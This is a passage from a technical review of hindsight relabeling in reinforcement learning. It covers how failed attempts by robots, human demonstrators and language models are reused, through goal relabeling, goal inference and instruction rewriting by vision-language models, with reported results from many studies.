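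LEO did well on many hard goals but often did worse than simpler methods on easy ones, probably because its network must produce outputs for all 512 goals without receiving the agent's current goal as input. Dual LEO adds an ordinary network that does receive the goal and learns from the same experience. When the goal was to collect a piece of coal, the LEO network learned a rough solution early, which gave the second network examples of success. The second network then learned a much better solution, although it never learned the task when trained alone.

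A fixed list of goals excludes states invented by a generator, but it can still contain goals the agent can't reach. In the main experiments, Matthews and colleagues therefore asked only for goals that the agent had already seen achieved at least once. This excludes goals that can never be met, but not goals that have become impossible in the current attempt.

Updating every goal also does not distinguish impossible goals from hard ones. If the agent never achieves a goal, even by accident, all its examples for that goal are negative, and the estimated values should fall towards zero whether the goal is impossible or just hard. After a billion steps in the full game, one version of Dual LEO made a stone pickaxe 87% of the time but an iron pickaxe, which is also possible in the game, 0% of the time.

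## What should be learned from a human demonstration that missed?

The failed attempts discussed so far came from learning agents, whose early actions are often close to random. A person's failed attempt is also evidence of what they were trying to do. Suppose someone steers a robot arm by remote control (teleoperation) to demonstrate putting a mug on a shelf. They grip the mug and lift it most of the way, but it slips and lands on the counter. Anyone watching could guess that the person wanted it on the shelf.

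A designer could use this recording in three ways:

- As a success at what it achieved, with the mug on the counter as the relabeled goal.
- As a flawed example of the original goal. The goal is still the shelf, and the policy learns from the movements that brought the mug closer, preferably without copying the slip.
- As a clue to what the person wanted. The learner infers the goal from the movements and then has to find its own way of reaching it. This is most useful when nobody recorded the instruction.

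### Relabeling an expert's demonstrations

*Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) applied relabeling to demonstrations. An expert passes through many other states on the way to a goal, so the method can use those states as goals too. For each recorded state s_t and action a_t, it adds training examples that replace the expert's goal with a later state from the same demonstration, s_{t+k}. GCSL does the same with an agent's own attempts.

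Ding and colleagues justify this by assuming that the demonstrations are approximately geodesics, meaning that the expert takes nearly the quickest route from any state to any later one. A failed demonstration meets this condition only in part. Until the slip, the person was lifting the mug fairly directly, so the recording is a good example of how to hold it 20 or 40 cm above the counter, but not of how to put it on the counter, since nobody would do that by lifting it almost to the shelf and dropping it. The states before the mistake should therefore make better relabeled goals than the final state.

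Their full algorithm, goalGAIL, combines HER with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for actions that look like the expert's. In goalGAIL, the discriminator D also receives the goal, and the agent's reward is

0.9 × (1 if the agent reaches the goal, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × log D(s, a, g).

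The researchers tested goalGAIL with 20 demonstrations on each of four simulated tasks: moving a point through four rooms, pushing a block with a moving point, pick-and-place with the Fetch arm, and stacking two blocks with the same arm. They measured the share of feasible goals that the agent could reach. On every task, goalGAIL learned considerably faster than HER, although HER reached the same level if it ran long enough. GAIL alone learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because it had no reward for reaching goals far from the demonstrations.

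Relabeling the demonstrations helped on all four tasks. It improved the final performance of behavioral cloning and sped up goalGAIL. In the four-rooms task, a policy cloned without relabeling could not reach many of the places the expert had passed through.

### Learning from flawed demonstrations

Ding and colleagues also tested demonstrations with mistakes. They made an optimal policy act at random in 40% of steps in the four rooms and in block pushing, 50% in pick-and-place and 10% in stacking, and added further noise to its actions in every task except stacking. Adding behavioral cloning to HER barely helped with these demonstrations, but GoalGAIL could still use them. The researchers suggest that this is because cloning trains the policy to match each action exactly, while a discriminator can reward any step in the right direction.

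This supports the idea that a flawed demonstration can still help teach its original goal, as long as the learner does not copy every action. But the mistakes in this test were random, so they varied in direction and didn't hide the general trend. People's mistakes are often more consistent. If every demonstrator lets go of the mug too early, a discriminator will learn to treat early release as expert behavior.

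The discriminator can also work without the recorded actions, by comparing the states before and after each step. On three of the four tasks, this version did better than HER with behavioral cloning, which had access to the actions. A person could therefore give a demonstration by moving the robot's arm by hand, which is easier than teleoperation and may lead to fewer mistakes.

### Play without an assigned goal

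Some recordings of people have no assigned goal for the person to miss. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) had people teleoperate a simulated robot arm however they liked at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. According to the paper, such play is far from random, because a person imagines a state they would like to see, such as a ball in a cup, chooses one of several ways to bring it about, and carries it out.

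The training method takes a random window of 32 steps, about one second of play, and uses its last state as the relabeled goal for every action in it. It does not use the person's own goal, which is unknown. If the person tries to throw the block into the drawer and misses, the recording becomes a successful example of putting the block next to the drawer. This is reasonable here because the designer wants a robot that can reach any state on request.

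For the same recording time, play also covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as much as random actions. People know what objects are for, so they press buttons and open drawers, which a robot moving at random rarely does.

The variety causes a problem for imitation. If one person pushes the block around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a policy that averages their actions pushes the block into the obstacle. *DreamFormer* (2026), a recent method for robots that follow language commands, still describes this as a problem for learning from play.

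Lynch and colleagues' solution, Play-LMP, uses three networks. The first reads a whole window and summarizes it as a "latent plan", a short list of numbers that can capture, for example, whether the block went left or right. The second sees only the first and last states and predicts which plans could connect them. The third is the policy, which receives the current state, the goal and one plan. Training minimizes

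(error in predicting the person's actions) + β × (KL divergence between the plans of the first two networks),

where β sets the weight of the second term. When the robot is in use, nobody has a recording of the future, so the second network supplies the plan, with a new one about every second.

Lynch and colleagues report that, on the 18 tasks, a single policy trained this way substantially outperformed separate policies trained on expert demonstrations. It also recovered better from disturbances and kept retrying until it succeeded. This may be because play includes many situations that a clean demonstration avoids, such as a block lying in an awkward place after a miss. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) trained a robot to imitate human play and then added the robot's own play to the data, which led to substantially better control.

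### Choosing goals that matter for the task

The ability to reach any state is less useful when a designer needs a robot to do one difficult task. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2022) point out that on such tasks HER can produce an agent that is good at reaching states near its starting position but cannot complete the task. Their method, HinDRL, relabels only with states from successful human demonstrations.

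After each attempt, HinDRL pairs every transition with several goals, drawn at random from the states in a small set of successful demonstrations. An encoder converts the new state and the goal into lists of numbers, z and z_g, and the reward is

1 if the distance between z and z_g is below a threshold, otherwise 0.

Unlike in ordinary hindsight relabeling, the attempt may never have come near the new goal, so many of the relabeled copies are failures. But every success is at a stage of the task that a demonstrator also went through. For the final goal, HinDRL keeps a growing collection of end states from successful attempts, because a plug can be in its socket in many slightly different positions.

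The researchers tested HinDRL in simulation on four tasks. The hardest used two robot arms to pick up two hanging audio cables and insert a 3.5 mm jack into its socket. The robots have grippers rather than hands with fingers, although the paper's title refers to "dexterous manipulation". The table shows success rates in percent over 12 random seeds. "RL with demonstrations" is the same underlying algorithm without relabeling.

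| Task | Behavioral cloning | RL with demonstrations | HER, final | HER, future | HinDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target via two other points | 82.1 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Bring two cable tips together | 88.9 | 99.7 | 32.0 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| Bring them together and align them | 57.9 | 83.5 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 90.8 |
| Insert the jack | 16.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 78.9 |

On the two simpler tasks, the choice of goals made little difference, except that HER with final states did poorly on the second. On the alignment task, both forms of HER did much worse than the same algorithm without relabeling, apparently because the agent practiced irrelevant goals.

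HinDRL's success rate on the insertion task fell from 79% with 55 demonstrations to 32% with ten, 18% with five and 13% with one, and it varied widely between runs. HER and RL with demonstrations never succeeded with ten or fewer.

The encoder matters too, since it determines when a state counts as close to a goal. The results in the table were obtained with encoders that experts designed for each task. A learned encoder that matches corresponding moments in different demonstrations did almost as well. One that ignored the order of events did worse, probably because it did not capture how far along the task was.

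HinDRL uses only successful demonstrations as a source of goals. Adding a failed one in full would be a mistake, because the states after a person dropped the cable would also become goals for the agent to practice. The states before the drop could be useful, but someone would have to mark when it happened.

### For which task is an attempt a good example?

HinDRL can choose relevant goals because the demonstrators all completed the same task. If a set of recordings covers many tasks and nobody noted which is which, the learner has to work out which task each attempt suits best. Eysenbach and colleagues address this in their 2020 paper with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behavior what reward someone was trying to earn. Their method is called Hindsight Inference for Policy Improvement (HIPI). It assigns task ψ to attempt τ with probability

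q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) × exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)).

Here p(ψ) is how often the task comes up, and R_ψ(τ) is the total reward the attempt would earn in that task. The normalizing term Z(ψ) adds up exp(reward) over all possible attempts, weighting each by how likely its actions are to lead to the states it contains. Z(ψ) is large for an easy task, in which many attempts earn a high reward.

To see why the normalizing term is needed, suppose that two tasks, taking a mug off a tray and putting it on a shelf, are equally common and both give partial credit.

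| Attempt | Reward for "off the tray" | Reward for "on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| Slides the mug along the counter | 10 | 1 |
| Lifts the mug almost to the shelf and drops it | 8 | 4 |

If each attempt were assigned to the task for which it has the highest reward, both would count as examples of taking the mug off the tray, and the shelf task would have none. HIPI estimates Z for each task by averaging exp(reward) over a batch of attempts. For a batch of these two attempts, log Z is 9.43 for the tray and 3.36 for the shelf. Subtracting log Z from the dropped-mug attempt's rewards gives −1.43 for the tray and 0.64 for the shelf, so HIPI assigns that attempt to the shelf with 89% probability. It assigns the other attempt to the tray with 95% probability.

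The attempt that dropped the mug thus keeps its original goal even though it failed, because it came closer to the shelf than the other attempt did. Outcome relabeling can't keep the original goal for a failed attempt, but this method requires a reward that gives partial credit.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that relabeling with this formula never increases the KL divergence between the data and an ideal agent's data. The improvement is at least as large as the average KL divergence between the original labels and the inferred ones. It should therefore be large for random behavior, which has little to do with the task the agent was given, and zero for optimal behavior, which already has the right labels. A person's failed demonstration presumably falls somewhere in between.

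For off-policy learning, HIPI relabels single transitions, with a Q-value in place of the total reward. On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, it learned at least as fast as HER and the other relabeling strategies tested. On versions of two tasks with much rarer rewards, only HIPI learned anything. Surprisingly, relabeling with random tasks did well with enough training updates per step, and on some tasks it beat relabeling with the final state.

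Another version of HIPI imitates the relabeled attempts. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations from trained agents for each of two simulated running robots, and took 900 demonstrations of nine desk tasks from Lynch and colleagues. They then deleted the task labels. Inferring the tasks before imitation led to much higher rewards than imitating everything without regard to the task, which did no better than random behavior. In a further test on one of the robots, they added a constant to the reward for one task. The full method was unaffected, but without the normalizing term, it assigned that task to a disproportionate share of the attempts and its performance dropped sharply.

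These demonstrations came from competent agents and people, so the tests show that HIPI can recover missing labels from good behavior, but they provide less evidence about failures. The formula also assumes that an attempt becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls, which fits small imperfections better than a sensible-looking plan that leads to a dead end.

### Children complete acts they have only seen fail

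Even young children can infer a goal from failures alone. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that could be pulled apart and a box with a button to press with a stick. One group of ten children saw an adult complete the act with each object. Another group only saw the adult try and fail, three times per object. With the box, the adult brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. The adult didn't comment on the failures or show any disappointment.

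The children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials. Those who had seen it succeed performed it in 38 of 50, so the failed demonstrations worked just as well. Children who saw no demonstration performed it in 12 of 50, and those who saw the adult handle the objects with no particular goal did so in 10 of 50. The children who had seen the failures did not first copy the misses or experiment. A learner that relabels outcomes would have learned from the same demonstrations how to press a stick against the box next to the button.

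Children of this age do sometimes copy movements exactly. In the group that saw the adult only handle the objects, nine out of ten children copied at least one of these arbitrary movements. Across the groups, children seem to have copied the adult's movements when there was no sign of a further purpose, and completed the act when there was.

In a second experiment with 60 other children, half saw a person's fingers slip off the ends of the dumbbell, and half saw a mechanical device with pincers make very similar movements. Afterwards, 60% of the children who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Apparently the children had to see the movements as somebody's attempt to do something.

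A learner can know the goal and still lack the skill to reach it. Children of this age found it hard to fit one of the objects, a plastic square with a hole, over a peg. Only five of ten managed it after seeing failed attempts, and four of ten after seeing it done correctly. A robot that sees a dropped mug and correctly infers that it was meant for the shelf still needs practice, a planner or a better demonstration to put it there.

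The demonstrator's reaction is another useful cue. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, a paper on how infants learn to use tools, notes that infants tend to reproduce only the goal when the adult's way of reaching it seems accidental ("Whoops") rather than intentional ("There"). Similarly, a robot's operator could press a button after a mistake, which would also show the designer which part of the recording to leave out.

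### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for inferring goals from failures. In its main example, an agent walks through a maze to get one of three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent wants the blue gem but uses its only key on the first door in the way, without realizing that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. Relabeling with the final state would treat this as a perfect demonstration of reaching the place where the agent got stuck.

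By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the observed actions is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal).

The goal an observer infers depends on how it expects an agent with each possible goal to act. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would never have wasted the key, so an observer who assumes perfect planning has to rule out the blue gem, which is the right answer. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning might estimate that an agent would act this way with probability 0.40 if it wanted the blue gem, 0.10 if it wanted the yellow one and 0.01 if it wanted the red one. If all three goals were equally likely at the start, the blue gem now has a probability of 0.40/0.51 = 78%.

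Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a short-sighted agent that considers only a limited, randomly chosen number of states before it acts. It explores state s with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/c), where f is the cost so far plus the estimated distance to goal g, and c sets how random the search is. It then carries out the partial plan and makes a new one when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer's algorithm keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and plan, and gives more weight to those that predict each new step correctly.

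The researchers asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points in ten recordings, six of which contained detours or failures. The algorithm's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgments, though the sample was very small. An older method, which assumes that the agent plans perfectly but sometimes takes a random action, correlated at 0.51. In another test, five people produced 30 recordings each. Three quarters of the way through a recording, the algorithm's top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem maze, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and 73% of the time in a word-building game with five possible words.

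The algorithm's inferences agree with people's, but it works under much simpler conditions than those in a kitchen. It needs a short list of possible goals and an exact model of the world, and in these tests an action always had the same effect. It also returns only a goal, not a way to reach it.

The researchers argue more broadly that machines should understand how people fail and not treat failure as "evidence that those goals were never desired". Replacing the original goal with the outcome does not necessarily involve that error, because the label "counter" can simply record where the mug went. The error occurs if someone later reads the relabeled data as a record of what people wanted, for example to decide which tasks the robot should practice most.

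### Matching the lesson to the mistake

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), which builds on this work, distinguishes mistakes in goals, plans and actions. This distinction also helps in deciding how to use a failed demonstration.

If the mug slips, the person had the right goal and a workable plan but made a mistake in an action. The recording is still a good example of how to pursue the original goal up to the slip. The designer can cut off the rest or use a learner that tolerates some bad steps.

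If the person uses up a key too early, the plan is at fault. The individual movements may be skillful, but imitating them with the gem as the goal would lead the robot into the same dead end. The robot can still learn from the recording how to get through the first door, and the recording is good evidence of which gem the person wanted.

If the person mishears "shelf" as "cupboard" and puts the mug in the cupboard, they have pursued the wrong goal but fully achieved it, so the demonstration should be labeled as putting a mug in the cupboard. Inferring the person's intention would also give "cupboard", with high confidence, even though the designer asked for the shelf. The mistake can be detected only by checking the recorded instruction, which is a reason to keep the instruction even when the training data no longer use it.

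The designer can tell a slip from a bad plan by asking the person to try again. A slip usually turns out differently the next time, while a bad plan fails at the same point until the person changes it.

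## How are instructions rewritten for robots?

Many current robots take their goals as sentences. No achieved-goal map can produce a sentence from the state, so a relabeler has to look at the attempt and describe it. Many descriptions of the same attempt will be true. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot picking up a banana, which fits both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". A relabeler can write a false sentence, or a true one that doesn't match how people will later give instructions.

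### Learning to write from successes

In HIGhER, the relabeler is an instruction generator that learns from the agent's successes. Cideron and colleagues tested it in a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects and instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", which combine size, shade, color and type. Whenever the agent fetched the right object, the reward confirmed that the instruction matched the final state, so the pair became a training example for the generator. The generator began to relabel failures after 1,000 successes, when it got only about one instruction in five right, and its accuracy eventually rose to 78%. The agent did nearly as well as one whose failures were relabeled by a program with perfect knowledge, while plain DQN succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps.

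The researchers expected the generator to make mistakes, so they also tested how label errors affect training. They took perfect labels and swapped each attribute with a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, only about 6% of labels have all four attributes right, yet the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. Part of the reason may be that these labels still contain about two true attributes on average, and an average of 1.7 was enough to pick out an object. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many attempts, but the errors of a relabeler that always confuses the same two colors would not.

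Unlike ordinary HER, HIGhER needs some successes before it can relabel anything. It also can't generate instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key".

In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022) applied the idea from the grid to a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of two objects. They compared two ways of replacing the instruction when the arm touched the wrong object. In HEIR, a program with access to the simulator wrote an instruction that matched the object touched. In HIPSS, a generator learned from successes, as in HIGhER, but used the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. On the hardest version, with nine colors and three shapes, the success rate was about 0.65 with HIPSS, 0.4 without relabeling and 0.3 with HEIR.

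This result is surprising because HEIR's labels were always right, while HIPSS got only 70 to 85% of words right. Röder and colleagues suggest that the errors made training more robust, and that relabeling does harm when the robot understood the instruction but moved badly. For example, if an arm aims for the green cube and bumps the blue one, the attempt doesn't show what the arm would do if asked for the blue one. But this second problem affects HIPSS as much as HEIR, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The evidence that inaccurate labels are better than true ones is weak, because each method had only five runs and the differences were much smaller on the easier versions.

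### One instruction for a whole group

A pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can describe a robot's attempt before the robot has ever succeeded. Xu and colleagues use one in Learning from Hindsight (LfH), their method for fine-tuning vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

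LfH extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has no value function. GRPO has the robot try the same instruction several times and scores each attempt by its advantage,

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing. LfH adds a second set of advantages:

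1. The policy makes a group of attempts at a command, eight in the simulations, and each attempt earns a reward of 0 or 1.
2. If the average reward is below 0.8, meaning that at most six of the eight succeeded, the VLM receives the video of an attempt, the command and a list of the objects in the scene. The prompt asks it for one instruction of under 20 words that describes what the robot did, or "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object.
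3. In a second query, the VLM judges whether an attempt fulfilled the new instruction. It does this for every attempt in the group. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
4. The policy trains on both the original and the relabeled versions. A cap on the relabeled part keeps a few noisy groups from dominating.

Suppose all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, and the new instruction is "put the tape in the bowl". Three attempts did this, one is unclear and four did not. The average reward is now 0.44, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.56 for the three successes, 0.06 for the unclear attempt and −0.44 for the four that failed the new instruction.

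The group has to share one instruction because if each attempt got its own description, nearly every attempt would earn a reward of 1, and GRPO would again have nothing to compare. With a shared instruction, the policy also learns what not to do when asked to put the tape in the bowl, because the four attempts that left the tape on the table count as failures.

### Why the exact correction fails

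The robot chose its actions in response to the original command g, but the policy now learns from them as responses to the new instruction g′. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each action by the ratio

π(a | s, g′) / π(a | s, g),

which is how much more likely the action is under the new instruction than under the old one. The exact correction, from the earlier method of hindsight policy gradients, multiplies the ratios of all steps so far, because the robot's current state also depends on its earlier actions.

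In Xu and colleagues' data, the median ratio for a single step was 0.94, so a typical action was almost as likely under either instruction. But the median product of these ratios was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², about the same as 0.94 multiplied by itself 436 times. About 17% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the largest 10% carried 69% of the total weight, so training would depend on a small part of the data. With this correction, relabeling did worse than plain GRPO, and rescaling the weights did not fix the problem.

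LfH uses only the ratio for the current step. This corrects for the choice of action but ignores the possibility that the policy would rarely reach that state under the new instruction. The resulting estimate is biased but far less noisy.

### Results in simulation and on a physical arm

The main tests used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks altered from familiar ones so that a robot can't rely on memorized movements. LfH matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. It also needed fewer attempts than GRPO with other VLA models. This saves robot time but not computing, since the VLM's work took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end processors.

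For the physical test, a Franka arm first learned nine tasks from 20 demonstrations each. These included moving the tape, the bowl and the green container, but never putting the container in the bowl. When the researchers asked for that, the arm never succeeded, and it often grasped the tape whatever the command. After 160 training attempts, the success rate was 56% with LfH and 22% with GRPO alone, with a person judging whether the arm had carried out the original command. The settings suggest 32 evaluation attempts per training step, so these rates would be 18 and 7 successes. That gap is too wide to be due to chance in the evaluation, but each method had only one training run, and a second might have given a different result.

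The command "close the microwave" shows more clearly how the labels work. With plain GRPO, the simulated robot kept approaching the same mug in much the same way. LfH rewarded other things the robot did, under instructions that described them, and the robot's attempts stayed more varied. Success at closing the microwave rose from 0% to 94%, and mug-directed behavior under that command fell to 0%, even though the robot had earned rewards for handling mugs under other instructions.

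When the researchers then assigned the new instructions to the wrong groups and left the attempts, rewards and advantages unchanged, success fell from 94% to 0%. So the policy uses the instruction to keep the behaviors separate, and the benefit depends on instructions that match what the robot did.

They also adapted hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), the 2023 method for language models, which trains a model to imitate relabeled attempts. After 20 training steps on one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, HIR had a success rate of 1.5%, GRPO 22.8% and LfH 29.1%. The size of the gap suggests that a good description is not enough if the policy then copies everything the robot did, although 20 steps is short and HIR was not designed for robots.

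### Removing the safeguards

Xu and colleagues tested several reduced versions of LfH. Performance improved only slightly when they paraphrased the original command but kept its rewards, kept the command but used the VLM to score it, or used random rewards. The gain came from combining a new instruction with rewards that fit it.

Removing any of three parts of the prompts also slowed learning. Without the list of objects, the labels became less consistent and less tied to the scene. Without the option to answer "Nothing", attempts in which the robot touched nothing were labeled as successes at invented tasks. Without "unsure", the VLM had to give a definite reward to videos that didn't show the outcome clearly.

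The choice of which groups to relabel also mattered. A threshold of 0.1, which selects only groups where every attempt failed, did worse than 0.5, and 0.8 did best. Relabeling every group did worse than the 0.8 threshold, probably because the new labels diluted the training on commands the robot could already follow. The size of the VLM mattered less. A model with 30 billion parameters achieved most of the gain of one with 235 billion.

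If the robot always fails in the same way, there is little to describe, and no safeguard helps. Adding some randomness to the robot's movements improved LfH more than it improved GRPO, but too much randomness made the attempts incoherent.

### False labels

Even with the full prompt, the VLM can still describe events that didn't happen. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the command was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the VLM labeled the attempt "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl".

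The VLM can also misjudge whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, averaged over the sources, where guessing would give 50%. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", which is a good reason to offer "unsure" as an option. LfH's first prompt has the VLM check whether the gripper touched an object, which is close to the kind of evidence the models judged worst. *FailBench* did not test the large models that LfH uses, but a smaller one from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69%.

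Training a model for a particular robot can make it much better at judging that robot's attempts. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by the same type of arm. But on attempts from other laboratories and robots, the model scored a random success above a random failure about as often as before the training (89% of the time, compared with 90%). A designer using a VLM as a judge should therefore check it against a sample of their own robot's attempts.

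Some false labels do more harm than others. Sumers and colleagues had a simulated robot lift objects at random in a room with ten kinds of object. Flamingo, an early VLM, named the lifted object from the final image, and the robot learned by imitating the relabeled attempts. One version of the prompt only asked what the object was, while the other also gave 32 examples with correct answers.

| Prompt | Labels with the right name | Robot's success | Success after dropping the least confident half of labels |
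|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Question with examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |

The examples made the labels more accurate, but the robot trained on them performed worse. Without the examples, most incorrect labels didn't mention any of the ten objects. Those words weren't used in later commands, so the errors did little harm. With the examples, Flamingo guessed one of the ten names when it was uncertain, and often named an object in the background. From those labels, the robot learned the wrong meaning of words it needed. Dropping the doubtful labels removed many of these errors.

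The errors in the lifting task were different from the noise that HIGhER tolerated, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A wrong name in the lifting task made the whole label wrong, whereas a swapped attribute in HIGhER's test usually left part of the instruction true.

A designer can give doubtful labels less weight instead of dropping them. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* for agents that follow directions through simulated buildings. When the agent strays from the route, a VLM writes directions for the path it actually took. The agent imitates that path, with a weight based on how well the text and its landmarks match the images. It also keeps learning from an expert's corrections under the original directions. In unfamiliar buildings, the success rate was 57.2% without relabeling, 58.6%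 with a fixed weight of 1, 59.1% with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 62.6% with weights based on the match.

The matched weights averaged about 0.3, and the comparison did not include a fixed weight of 0.3, so some of the gain may come from the average weight rather than from matching. The score also depends on more than accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, accurate directions received a lower weight because their landmarks looked small in the images.

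### True labels with the wrong detail

Relabeling raised the success rate by only one percentage point on Kim and colleagues' second set of routes, where directions average about 120 words instead of 32. The researchers suspect that long, detailed directions are harder to write correctly. Short labels are less likely to contain errors, but they leave out more detail.

Sumers and colleagues found that the wording of the question determines which true description the robot learns. They labeled the same attempts twice, first asking "What is this object?" and then "What color is this object?" A robot trained on the first labels followed instructions with object names 83% of the time, and one trained on the second followed instructions with colors 81% of the time. When they asked "Is this food or a toy?", Flamingo often answered "toy" or "both" for the fruit and vegetables, because the objects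 looked like toy food. Those answers were arguably true, but they didn't teach the distinction the researchers wanted. The robot then lifted the right kind of object 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A few examples of the intended usage raised this to about 85%.

LfH's prompt specifies short, generic names, so "akita_black_bowl_1" becomes "bowl". This keeps labels consistent between attempts. But if there is a black bowl and a white bowl on the table, "pick up the bowl" fits both, and the policy can't learn from that label which one to take. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid this ambiguity by labeling the same robot data in several styles. One style gives the object's coordinates in the image, which identifies the object even when words don't.

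The level of detail also affects the comparison within a group. If the new instruction were "touch an object", all eight attempts might succeed, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. If the instruction were "push the tape slightly to the left with the tip of one finger", only the attempt it describes might succeed, and the policy would learn to follow a command that nobody is likely to give.

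Two studies of successful recordings suggest that detail should supplement the general goal. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the labels of 47,159 recordings from an average of 9 words to 97, adding information such as which arm to use, how to approach the object and where to touch it. Policies did best when between a third and a half of the training steps used detailed labels. With the best mixture, they succeeded in 86.8% of the easier simulated tasks, compared with 71.8% with the original short labels alone. On a physical two-armed robot, a policy trained on an equal mixture scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 with short labels alone. The wording of the labels wasn't the only difference, though, because in the largest experiment the detailed set contained 5,872 selected recordings and the short-label set contained all 86,662.

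Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *See Less, Specify More*, kept the original instruction and added a description of the current step, such as how to approach the object. In their main tests, this worked better than replacing the instruction. They could keep it because the recorded attempts had completed the original task. Keeping the instruction for a failed attempt would teach the robot, for example, that dropping tape into a bowl is a way to put the green container there. LfH instead keeps the original instruction in a separate copy of the attempt, and that copy gets a reward of 0.

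A more detailed label helps only if the policy responds to the detail. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot policies could grasp objects in the right place, for example a hot pan by its handle. None succeeded more than 30% of the time, and changing the command from "pick up the pan" to "pick up the pan by the handle" made little difference. The paper recommends training data that pair precise language with matching behavior. Relabeled attempts could supply such pairs, since a robot that grasps a pan in various places will sometimes grasp the handle. But the relabeler would have to identify where the gripper touched the pan, and the models in *FailBench* were worst at judging contact.

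## How are instructions rewritten for language models?

A language model's whole attempt is text, so the relabeler doesn't have to judge from a video whether a gripper touched a pan. But many instructions to language models are questions with one right answer, and changing the description of a wrong answer doesn't correct it.

### Asking for a wrong answer

Hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023 as the first use of hindsight relabeling for language models, handles wrong answers in a simple way. It repeats two phases:

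1. The model answers questions from a training set. Each question comes with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and the model picks its words with some randomness so that its answers vary.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution. Right answers keep their instruction, and wrong answers get a new one, "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the pairs by supervised learning.

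One test question lists nine things, six of them fruit, and asks how many are fruit. Suppose the model answers 7. Training on that answer with the original instruction would teach the model a mistake. The new instruction asks for a wrong answer, so 7 is a correct example of following it. But the example gives little information about the right answer, and users will only ask for right answers.

If a model learned separately for each instruction, HIR would do no better than filtered imitation, which trains only on the right answers. Any advantage has to come from skills that both instructions use, such as reading the question, or from the contrastive loss, a term that HIR adds to the training objective.

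For a batch of n examples, let p_ik be the probability that the model gives answer i in response to the question and instruction of example k. The contrastive loss for example i is

−log [p_ii / (p_i1 + p_i2 + … + p_in)].

Suppose the batch contains the fruit question twice, once with each instruction, and the model answers 7 with probability 0.4 under both. The loss for the wrong answer is −log(0.5) = 0.69. If the probability of 7 under the "correct" instruction falls to 0.1, the loss drops to −log(0.8) = 0.22. The contrastive loss can therefore use a wrong answer as negative feedback, which plain imitation can't do. However, the other examples in a batch usually contain different questions, and the loss makes 7 less likely for those too, even when 7 is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test HIR without this loss, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from it.

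The experiments involved training FLAN-T5-large, a small model, on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. PPO, the on-policy algorithm also compared with GCSL, received a reward of 1 for each right answer.

| Method | Average accuracy over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.8% |
| PPO | 34.7% |
| Filtered imitation | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 64.1% |
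| HIR | 67.7% |

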